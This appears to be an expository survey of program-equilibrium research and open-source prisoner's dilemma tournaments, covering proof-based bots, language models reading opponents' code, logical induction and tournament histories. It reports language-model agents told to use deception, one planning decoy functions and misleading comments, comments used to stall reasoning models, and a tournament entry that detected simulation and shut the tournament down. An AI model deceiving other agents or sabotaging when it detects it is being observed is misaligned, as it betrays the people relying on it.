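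Models are much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program might never stop, it produced a demonstration that passed the checking software only 41% of the time. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that the accuracy of eight leading models fell towards chance when a proof was more than ten steps deep, largely because the models increasingly answered that the statement had no proof. A program that relied on such a model would often defect against good partners, as a FairBot does when its proof limit is too small.

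If a model can write a proof that ordinary software can check, nobody has to trust the model's judgement. Over about two months, Duclaux and colleagues built a library of about 159,000 lines for the proof assistant Lean, most of it written by language-model agents. The library contains a proof that, in the proof system they chose, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates whenever both have the same proof limit. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture about the outcome of this match.

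1. Swapping C and D throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, and the reverse.
2. The proof system treats the two symbols alike, so the swap must also exchange the programs' moves. One of them therefore cooperates and the other defects.
3. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must be the defector.

### Misleading comments, names and clutter

An opponent's author can add text to the program that misleads a model but doesn't change the program's move. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such text on 17 models that predicted the output of Python programs without reasoning first. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

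| Change to the program | Loss |
|---|---|
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading printed messages | 13.3 |
| Comments with a plausible but false hint | 11.1 |
| Code that never runs | 6.5 |
| Uninformative names | 4.6 |
| Needlessly complicated conditions | 1.6 |
| The last three together | 14.0 |

A tournament program can delete comments before it calls the model, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did for two of their three versions of SPARC. Messages and unused code are harder to remove safely. Reasoning made models more resistant to most of these changes, but reasoning models used two to three times as many tokens when the text contradicted the code. The reasoning model QwQ-32B produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens in response to a false hint. In a timed match, a program could therefore use a single comment to stall its opponent.

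False names can mislead models more directly. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated code. The models' answers often shifted towards what the new names suggested, and neither different prompts nor further training fully prevented this. The study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

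*When Names Disappear* (2025) suggests that memory is part of the reason. When the input to a published test was changed, models sometimes still gave the original answer, but they did so much less often once the names were different. This could matter for well-known strategies, which models have probably seen many times in training. SPARC removed names but didn't test false ones, such as a DefectBot called TitForTat.

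### Models that write programs against each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. From the second match on, each agent first saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python function. During the match, the function received the opponent's current source code and could analyse it, but couldn't call a model.

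The researchers gave each agent one of three objectives: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The deceptive agents took some advantage of them but didn't substantially outscore their opponents overall.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still responded to the code they had read. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

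The experiment is weak evidence about one-round matches. In a ten-round match, tit-for-tat can respond to the opponent's moves without understanding its code, but a program that plays one round has no earlier moves to respond to. The experiment also doesn't distinguish an agent that misread its opponent from one that read it correctly but chose a poor reply.

A second game provides a clearer example of reading. Two players collect coins on a small grid, and each can reduce the other's score by taking coins of the other's colour. A deceptive agent worked out from its opponent's code that the opponent always moved greedily towards a coin and never used random numbers or the game's history. It then wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best reply. The agent also planned to include a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contained neither.

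To see which objectives would last, the researchers used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change if successful types multiplied. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. These results concern instructions given to one model, which kept rewriting its programs, so they don't show that any particular program is in equilibrium.

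In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote ten pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, writing the two programs in each pair independently. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. The prompt also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback. This advice could produce much of the cooperation without any comparison of the code, so the result may be a smaller improvement on CliqueBot than it appears.

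### Code or a description

A model may not need the opponent's full source code if it has a good description. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. At each step, the model received either the opponents' code or a summary in words, and wrote a program to beat them. If the program lost, the model could revise it up to ten times.

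The researchers then tested the resulting strategies against 43 programs written by people. The score was the average winnings minus the loss to the most damaging opponent. Strategies written from code scored 122.1, and those written from descriptions scored 67.7. This suggests that the descriptions left out useful details, although the version with code also limited the prompt to the five most important opponents. The result is only indirect evidence of how well the model understood an opponent, because the 43 test programs weren't the ones it had read about and the revisions used results from actual play. Rock-paper-scissors also has no cooperative partners to recognise, since one player's gain is always the other's loss.

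### Strategies in ordinary language

In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, announced in 2025, each participant submits a few paragraphs describing a strategy instead of a program. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads two participants' descriptions and, acting for one of them, the dictator, divides a fixed sum between the two. Every strategy plays every other, and the scoring gives less weight to each additional unit of money, so an even split produces the highest combined score. The announcement links to simple initial results but doesn't discuss them.

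A commenter expected entrants to end up searching for text that makes the model favour them regardless of the other strategy, and proposed using programs that could read or run each other instead. The reply was that people review the submissions and reject clear attempts to manipulate the model, and that programs had proved unworkable because analysers are too complex to analyse one another. With a language model, nobody has to write an analyser, but in this game the text the model reads can also change how it decides.

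## Acting on partial knowledge or a measure of similarity

After reading an opponent's code, a language model or a person might give it a 70% chance of cooperating. But if the opponent uses no random numbers or clock, its code already determines its move, so the 70% reflects the reader's incomplete understanding of what the code does.

### A probability for a fixed program's move

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be uncertain about the output of a computer whose algorithm is known. The output may depend on an unseen coin toss, which can be learned only by looking at the coin, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which anyone can work out with enough calculation. Uncertainty about a deterministic opponent is like uncertainty about the digit.

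Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the digit is in fact even. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, because anything implies a true statement of arithmetic. A reasoner that obeys the rule must be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. For the same reason, the only probabilities it could give to "this opponent will cooperate" are 0 and 1.

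Logical induction relaxes this requirement by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The traders who buy and sell at these prices are programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

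A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover has proved the statement, the trader gains 50 cents every day, and it has risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

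Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each a limited budget and giving those further down the list less weight. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, lists twelve properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. The researchers designed logical inductors to have only two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten properties follow from these two.

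In the long run, a logical inductor's price for every provable statement approaches $1, and its price for every refutable one approaches zero. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes much longer on larger inputs. For large enough n, the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1, even if running the program on that input would take until long after day n. When efficient traders can find no pattern to use, prices approach the overall frequency, so if 70% of an endless series of opponents cooperate, the price of "this opponent cooperates" tends to 70 cents.

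An opponent might also compute the price of the statement that it will cooperate, and cooperate only if the price is below 50 cents. Any firm prediction would then be wrong. The price of such statements tends to 50 cents, which is reasonable but doesn't help in choosing a move.

None of this helps a program that has ten seconds to decide. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense still leaves a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing about the 20 opponents that each 2013 entry faced. No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices either. Suppose one could calculate a deadline by which the price of each provable statement must pass 90 cents, another for 99 cents, and so on. It could then decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists, which no program can do. It would search for a proof while checking the price, and conclude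 that there is none if the price missed a deadline. The price of an unprovable statement always misses one eventually, because it settles below $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use and call their running time "abysmal". A program facing a single opponent would also need to focus its computation on one statement, which a logical inductor can't do.

### A belief over possible opponents

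Duclaux and colleagues study what a program could do with its probabilities, leaving aside how it might arrive at them. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of its opponent's source code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map determines the belief from the opponent's actual program. A map that always puts 100% on the right program gives the usual program game, and a map that produces the same belief for every opponent reveals nothing about the opponent.

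Any of the earlier programs can be adapted to receive a belief. The adapted FairBot works as follows.

1. It takes each program in the belief in turn.
2. It searches for a proof that this program would cooperate if it knew for certain that it was facing the adapted FairBot.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof.
4. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold that measures how cautious it is.

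For example, suppose the belief is 60% FairBot, 10% CooperateBot and 30% DefectBot. FairBot and CooperateBot total 70%, so the program cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. If the belief is 20% FairBot, 60% CooperateBot and 20% DefectBot, the total is 80% and the program cooperates at either value of α. The table gives the average score for each move under the 2013 payoffs, assuming that a FairBot does whatever this program does.

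| Belief | Total | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% FairBot, 10% CooperateBot, 30% DefectBot | 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% FairBot, 60% CooperateBot, 20% DefectBot | 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The program should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, but no value of α makes it do both, because 80% meets any threshold that 70% meets. The total measures p, the chance that the other program cooperates if this one does, but not q, the chance that it cooperates even if this one defects. An entrant could fix this by counting only programs that would also defect against a defector. The totals would then be 60% and 20%, and a threshold just above 1/2 would give the right answer in both cases.

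The adapted program also loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. If the transparency map produces the first belief when the opponent is actually DefectBot, a program with α = 0.6 cooperates and gets 0, even though every proof it found was correct. The second step is another source of error because it assumes the candidate is certain whom it is facing, while the real opponent also has only a belief.

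### Changes that the opponent can't see

Some kinds of partial knowledge are of no use. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change its program's move without changing what the opponent observes. This means that for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every move, a second program produces the same belief in the opponent and makes that move. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that the players don't choose at random.) In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

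The proof is short. Suppose that programs A and B are in equilibrium and both cooperate.

1. A's author replaces A with a program that looks the same to B but defects when it receives the belief that A received.
2. B receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
3. The new program also receives the same belief as A did, since that depends only on B, so it defects.
4. A's author now gets 3 points instead of 2, so A and B were not in equilibrium after all.

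The same replacement rules out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing only its own move. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium under every transparency map, because neither reacts to what the other player submits.

If even one player in the prisoner's dilemma has undetectable deviations, both players defect in every pure equilibrium. By the argument above, the player with undetectable deviations defects. The other player would then get 0 by cooperating but at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too.

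Test runs against stand-ins are a practical example, since they don't show how the opponent plays against anyone else. The theorem shows that a cleverer rule for interpreting the results won't help in such cases, because a partner and an exploiter produce the same results.

The condition is hard to meet because a lookalike must exist for every program, belief and move. If some changes are visible and others aren't, the theorem doesn't determine whether cooperation is possible.

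### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues investigated these intermediate cases with eight programs. CooperateBot, DefectBot, JusticeBot, FairBot and CUPOD appeared earlier, and the other three test their opponents against simple stand-ins. In each experiment, the researchers adapted all eight to receive beliefs and gave them the same threshold α. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. These make the decision rule p − q > 1/3, so cooperation is easier to sustain than under the 2013 payoffs.

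The beliefs gave the highest probability to the opponent's real program and lower probabilities to programs that differed more from it. The researchers measured the difference between two programs in two ways. The behavioural measure counted how many of the eight programs the two would treat differently. The syntactic measure counted the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

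For example, FairBot and JusticeBot make different moves against two of the eight programs, while FairBot and DefectBot differ against three. At one setting of the behavioural map, each difference divides a program's weight by about 2.7. If the opponent is FairBot, the resulting belief assigns a probability of 67% to FairBot, 9% to JusticeBot, 3% to DefectBot and similar or smaller amounts to each of the rest. The programs FairBot would cooperate with have a total probability of 77%, so an adapted FairBot cooperates if the threshold α is 0.7 and defects if it is 0.8.

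To compare the two measures, the researchers calculated each map's transparency level, which is how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity it removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They tested levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each. They also simulated populations with random starting mixtures, in which successful programs multiplied. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

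| Threshold α | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.8 and the behavioural measure, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a level of 0.47. At 0.48 and every higher level, full cooperation was also possible and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated in about 20% of matches.

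More cautious programs needed more transparency. At α = 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every program it believes its opponent could be. Its beliefs always give DefectBot some probability unless it knows exactly which program it faces, so cooperation requires full transparency.

All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation at full transparency, and FairBot survived in every one. CooperateBot and JusticeBot survived alongside it in 955 of them. In a population of only CooperateBots or only JusticeBots, another program in the set could have profited by exploiting them, but no program in the set could outscore FairBot in a population of FairBots.

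Two of the programs run FairBot against DefectBot and would defect if FairBot cooperated there. FairBot defects because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. So to prove that either program will cooperate with it, FairBot must prove that its own search fails. It is not known whether such a proof can be short enough for FairBot to find. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, full cooperation is still stable at high transparency, but with more cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

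The results also depend on which programs are in the set. An equilibrium here means only that neither player would gain by switching to another of the eight programs. None of the eight is a DefectBot written to resemble FairBot, but somebody could submit one to an open tournament. The behavioural measure would also be hard to use in a real match, because the researchers calculated it from the outcomes of all the matches between the eight programs, which is what an entrant is trying to predict.

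### Cooperating with similar programs

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each program receives still less information, only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. If both programs cooperate, each gets G points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets G + 1 and the other gets 0. With G = 2, these are the 2013 payoffs.

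In the simplest version, each program receives a number and cooperates if that number is at most its threshold θ. Otherwise it defects. The programs differ only in their thresholds, so the difference between them is the gap between θ₁ and θ₂. The number each program receives is this gap plus random noise, drawn separately for each program.

Suppose the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If one player submits a threshold of 1/2 and the other 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first program cooperates when the noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates when it is at most 1/2, which happens half the time. If both submit 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both always cooperate.

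To check whether this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − x, for a small x, which makes the gap x. The opponent cooperates when x plus the noise is at most 1, so it defects with probability x. The player cooperates only when x plus the noise is at most 1 − x, so it defects with probability 2x. The player gains one point from each of its own extra defections and loses G points from each of the opponent's, so it gains 2x and loses Gx. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if G is at least 2. The 2013 payoffs just meet this condition, so a player who lowers its threshold a little neither gains nor loses. Raising the threshold above the opponent's never helps, because the player cooperates just as often and the opponent may cooperate less.

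With this noise, any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and so is mutual defection. Players who haven't agreed on a threshold may do badly. If one submits 0.4 and the other 0.8, the gap is 0.4, so the first program always defects while the second still cooperates 40% of the time. Under the 2013 payoffs, the first averages 1.8 points and the second 0.6, so the second player would have done better with DefectBot. This is a milder form of CliqueBot's weakness, since the programs have to be close but no longer identical.

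### What the noise does

Noise makes cooperation with inexact copies possible. Without it, a player facing a threshold of 0.8 can submit 0.3. The gap between the thresholds is 0.5, so the opponent cooperates and the player's own program defects. A player can exploit any threshold above zero this way, so both programs cooperate in equilibrium only if both thresholds are exactly zero, in which case they behave like CliqueBots. With noise, a player can't be sure of keeping the gap just below the opponent's threshold, and any increase in the gap makes the opponent slightly more likely to defect.

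The shape of the noise matters but the amount does not, because if the noise doubles, the players can double their thresholds and have the same game as before. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under the 2013 payoffs, if the noise has a single most likely value and can take any value, the equilibria are the pairs of equal thresholds at or below that most likely value. Normally distributed noise falls below its most likely value half the time, so in the best equilibrium each program cooperates half the time and each player averages 1.5 points, compared with 2 for evenly spread noise. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is impossible for any G, because the programs would have to cooperate whatever number they received, and defecting against a program that always cooperates scores higher.

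A measure of difference built for the purpose can support other outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in a prisoner's dilemma like theirs, both players get the same score in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both, provided the measure meets three conditions. It must treat the two players alike, show the smallest differences between copies, and allow a program to appear as different as possible whichever move it makes.

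### Training networks to recognise similarity

In these examples, a program is a single number. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in a game where cooperating is itself a complicated task. Each network had to produce a function that turned ten numbers into three. The closer its function was to one fixed target, the more it cooperated, and the closer to another target, the more it defected. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected fully. Each network also received a noisy measure of how much its outputs differed from the other network's on a sample of inputs.

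The researchers trained the two networks in turns, improving each one's score against the current version of the other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended close to mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and training from a random start almost never produced such an opponent.

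In another 28 runs, each network first learned to score well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks, which taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was small and defect when it was large. When the paired networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

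The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, then unlearned some of that cooperation while training against each other. The practice also taught them to distinguish copies from random networks, which is much easier than distinguishing a partner from a network trained to exploit them. The researchers acknowledge that this could lead a network to cooperate with opponents that are too different from it.

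### When similarity is misleading

Similarity alone doesn't indicate cooperation, since two DefectBots are identical and both defect. But similarity is useful to a program that cooperates only with programs like itself. If the opponent decides in the same way, it will cooperate when this program does and defect when it doesn't, so p − q is close to 1.

The measure therefore has to reflect how the opponent decides in this match, and many natural measures don't. FairBot and CUPOD have the same code with C and D swapped, yet FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Comparing behaviour can also mislead. In the eight-program set, one program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. This program and JusticeBot each treat two programs differently than FairBot does. But JusticeBot cooperates with FairBot, while this program defects because FairBot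 is one of the two it treats differently.

A player can take advantage of a measure that averages over many situations by changing its behaviour only in the situations that will arise. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse programs whose chance of cooperating falls steadily from 1, when they see no difference, to 0, when they see a difference of a. The measure compares two programs' chances of cooperating at every value from 0 to K and takes the average gap. But if the noise is never more than ε, near-copies see only values from 0 to about ε. A player can defect more often within this narrow range and hardly affect the average. Two such programs are in equilibrium only if

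G ≥ 1 + aK/ε.

With a = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and K = 0.5, G must be at least 2, so the 2013 payoffs are just large enough. If the measure averages over twice the range, with K = 1, G must be at least 3, and the 2013 payoffs are too small.

An opponent might also falsify the number directly. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who can try to make the difference that the other program receives zero, and who sometimes succeed. Let s be the chance of success, and suppose that honest copies always cooperate with each other. A program that always defects then gets cooperation with probability s, so p − q is 1 − s. Defecting is the better choice if the attempt succeeds more than half the time under the 2013 payoffs, or more than 80% of the time with G = 5. This is much more damaging than ordinary noise, which players can compensate for by adjusting their thresholds.

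In these games, something outside the two programs supplies the number that measures how similar they are. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator who wants both sides to cooperate, or agents that can see that the same code base produced them both. A 2013 entry had neither, so it would have had to calculate the number from its opponent's source code, and the opponent's author could choose that code to make the number as small as possible.

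## How these methods did in tournaments

Strangers have entered programs using these methods in the LessWrong tournaments of 2013 and 2014, and later in a tournament on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In 2013, each program played each opponent once. In the other two tournaments, programs played each opponent repeatedly, so they could also respond to the opponent's earlier moves.

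### The 2013 result and its reruns

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists Margaret Sy as the winner of the 21 entrants, with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and an anonymous participant called THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

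Three people happened to submit the same CooperateBot, and the copies scored 24, 28 and 26. A CooperateBot gets 2 points from every opponent that cooperates, so 12, 14 and 13 opponents cooperated with them. The copies faced the same opponents apart from one another, so chance alone produced the four-point spread, which was larger than the three-point gap between first and third place.

A commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day.

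| Entrant | What the program did | Tournament | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Mirror program with a quining test | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, 80% defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Mirror program that defected if the opponent's code changed size | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res | Long program aimed at many special cases | 33 | 32.93 |
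| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Random, even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| itaibn | Random, somewhat disguised | 34 | 28.42 |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |

All four random programs were lucky in the tournament. Sy's would cooperate with about 4 of its 20 opponents on average, but it cooperated with only one. Cooperating scores one point less than defecting whatever the opponent does, so the missing cooperation accounts for about three of the four points by which Sy's program beat its average score.

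Some noise remains even after 100 reruns, since the two coin-tossing programs work the same way but their means differ by 0.45 points. So8res's lead over the better of them is no larger than this difference. Quinn's lead over selbram is about twice as large.

### What inspecting the opponent was worth

The two programs at the top of the reruns hardly ever cooperated. Selbram's program defected against everyone in the tournament and scored 34. Defecting earns 3 points against an opponent that cooperates and 1 against an opponent that defects, so 7 of its 20 opponents cooperated. If it also defected every time in the reruns, about 8 opponents cooperated with it on average.

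The mean score of Quinn's program implies that 10 opponents cooperated with it, two more than with selbram's. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots as bait, giving up the 3 extra points it could have gained by exploiting them. It gained 4 points by taking 3 instead of 1 from each of the two additional opponents. The difference accounts for its lead of about one point. Quinn's program therefore profited from inspection mainly by misleading other inspectors, and it never used inspection to find a partner.

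The same arithmetic shows how the whole field responded to programs that cooperated more or less often.

| Program | Cooperated | Opponents that cooperated with it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBots | 100% | 65% | 26.1 |
| Even-odds random programs | 50% | 56% | 32.3 |
| Sy's program | 20% | 47% | 34.95 |
| Selbram's program | 0% | 40% | 36.15 |

Going from never cooperating to always cooperating raised the share of opponents that cooperated by 25 percentage points. Under these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if that share rises by more than 50 points. A program that couldn't tell its opponents apart therefore did best by defecting against all of them.

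These figures also give a rough count of errors. Under the decision rule, defecting is the right reply to a CooperateBot, but about 11 of the 18 other entries cooperated with it in an average rerun. Defecting is also the right reply to selbram's program. Of the 17 other entries that were not CooperateBots, 13 defected against it in the tournament and 4 cooperated. So the entrants were better at protecting themselves than at exploiting others. Some of the failures to exploit were deliberate, as Quinn's was, and others came from programs that chose at random.

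BloodyShrimp's entry did best among the programs that still tried to reward partners. Its size test was meant to exploit mirror programs but mostly caught opponents that ran simple tests like JusticeBot's. A plain DefectBot would probably have done at least as well as the entry's mean of 34.37. Selbram's program got HonoreDB's entry to cooperate, which a DefectBot would not have done. Without the 2 points from that cooperation, it would have averaged about 34.

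### Why the inspectors did badly

Chance explains which program came first, but not why inspection helped so little. Of the 14 entries that were neither random programs nor CooperateBots, only 4 beat both coin-tossing programs in the reruns, and the other 10 would have scored more by tossing a coin.

The mix of entrants had a larger effect. Seven of the 21 entries, the CooperateBots and the random programs, ignored their opponents, and nobody submitted a DefectBot. One commenter thought the serious entrants had focused on fooling one another and neglected the very simple programs. BloodyShrimp largely agreed, but added that some entrants had expected simple programs, though not so many, and had spared them on purpose to mislead the complex ones.

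A small change to the field would have altered the ranking. If three DefectBots had replaced the three CooperateBots and nothing else had changed, Selbram's program would have scored 2 points less in each of those games and averaged about 30. BloodyShrimp's program, which got only 2 points from each CooperateBot because it cooperated with them, would have scored 1 point less in each game and averaged about 31, moving from fourth place to second. Sy's would have fallen to about 29.

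The random programs' scores depended even more on the other entrants. They averaged 32 points, but would have averaged 10 if every opponent had recognised them and defected. A commenter predicted that they would be "utterly destroyed" in a second tournament, because testing for them is easy. Several people who had not tested for them said they would have if they had expected so many.

Programming errors spoiled some serious attempts. Nshepperd's program had a faulty replacement for eval and averaged 26.55. HonoreDB found that parts of another program didn't work on the organiser's system, hastily removed them, and averaged 26.43. Both programs did only slightly better than CooperateBot. One entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but still submitted it.

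BloodyShrimp saw few errors apart from nshepperd's, but some programs worked as intended and still chose the wrong move. Entry O, by caa, first checked whether the opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. If it did, O played the move that the opponent would make against DefectBot. O therefore defected against mirror programs and cooperated with CooperateBots, the wrong move in both cases. It still came eighth in the reruns, with a score of 31.06, ahead of nine entries that were neither random programs nor CooperateBots.

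Only the program with the highest total won a prize, so a program with widely varying scores had a better chance of winning than a steady one with the same average. BloodyShrimp thought this was probably a large part of why people submitted random programs. Another participant complained that awarding a single prize turns a game in which both players can gain into one in which somebody has to lose.

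The task was also hard, and Scheme made it harder. One entrant who submitted a CooperateBot had written more complex strategies in Python but couldn't translate them in time. BloodyShrimp took the untidy layout of much of the code as a sign that few entrants had experience with Lisp. The difficulty helps explain the mix of entries, since people who can't finish a program that inspects its opponent submit something simple. The tournament is therefore a weak test of the methods themselves, because it measured what volunteers could build in a few weeks in an unfamiliar language.

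### The 2014 tournament

In the 2014 tournament, programs could run their opponents but not read their code. All 11 entries played one another in matches of 100 rounds. The lower-scoring half then dropped out and the rest played again, until one entry was left or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated the whole contest 1,000 times and ranked the entries by how often they came first.

| Contests | What happened | First place |
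|---|---|---|
| 963 | CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the final and cooperated throughout | All three |
| 32 | TatForTit survived the first stage and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot didn't | TatForTit |
| 5 | Both TatForTit and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot dropped out before the final | CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot |

CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place overall with 968 wins each, only five more than VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. Most of the programs were deterministic, so the 1,000 contests were nearly identical. Repeating the contest averaged out what little chance there was, but it did not test how the programs would do against a different set of opponents.

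All three leaders simulated later rounds and generally cooperated only if the opponent would punish a defection. They recognised one another as punishers and got 300 points each from their matches, the most that two players can both get.

Most of that cooperation came from repetition. SimHatingTitForTat ran no simulations. It played tit-for-tat, but defected against any opponent that had departed from tit-for-tat earlier in the match. According to its author, it had the second-highest average score, behind CheeseBot, and survived the first stage in all 1,000 contests. The most elaborate simulator, Pip, used almost 500 lines of code to sort opponents into types such as "Extortionist". It never survived the first stage, and defected against its own copy.

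Simulation made a difference near the end of a match. Everyone knew round 100 was the last, so nobody could punish a defection there. A tit-for-tat player that defects only in that round beats plain tit-for-tat by 302 points to 297. DavidMonRoBot beat SimHatingTitForTat this way. Once most of the remaining programs were cooperating, margins this small decided which ones advanced.

CheeseBot's author later described a simple program that closes this gap. It defects forever once either player has defected. In round 98 it also simulates the opponent's last two rounds, and defects at once if it finds a defection there. An opponent that cooperates to the end gets 9 points from the last three rounds. One that would defect in round 99 or 100 gets at most 3, because the program defects in all three. One that defects in round 98 while the program is still cooperating gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Cooperating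 throughout is therefore the best reply, and two copies of the program do so.

The 2014 leaders are good evidence that simulation can protect cooperation when repeated play already makes it worthwhile. Their approach can't be carried over to a game played once, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone, so they provide hardly any evidence about how to recognise a partner in such a game.

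Even a program that could see the match history could lose many points by misclassifying its opponent. DavidMonRoBot was written to defect in the last round against any opponent it classified as not simulating. It misclassified SimpleTFTseerBot, which simulated the last round from the start of the match, found the defection and defected immediately. The two then defected for the whole match. DavidMonRoBot lost about 200 points as a result, while its last-round defection could have gained it 2.

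The elimination rule also changed which moves were good. Against CheeseBot, TatForTit defected in round 98, and the match ended 298 to 293. TatForTit scored 2 points less than it would have with full cooperation, but CheeseBot scored 7 less and was eliminated. TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot 300 to 295 by defecting in round 99. It won all 32 contests in which it survived the first stage and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot did not, even though its author had accidentally swapped two values in its code. In the four contests where both survived, they defected against each other for almost the whole match and were both eliminated.

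The organiser also entered SimpleTFTseerBot by mistake. Its author had asked to replace it with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, but both took part. Several entrants had written code to exploit the sample programs, expecting them to compete, but the sample programs did not take part and the code was of little use.

### The Manifold tournament

Isaac King, who organised the Manifold tournament, received 62 programs, but only 42 competed. He removed eight beforehand, one because its author never sent the code and seven because they changed variables outside their own function. Another 12 failed once play began: eight had syntax errors, three returned something other than 0 or 1, and one ran an opponent that contained a trap.

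The trap exploited a fault in King's software. His function for running other programs left traces that let a program detect it was being simulated. When one entry detected this, it shut down the entire tournament, and under the rules King disqualified the program that had simulated it. The entry with the trap finished 11th.

Multicore's winning program avoided the trap by building its own copy of the opponent with the code King used for real matches.

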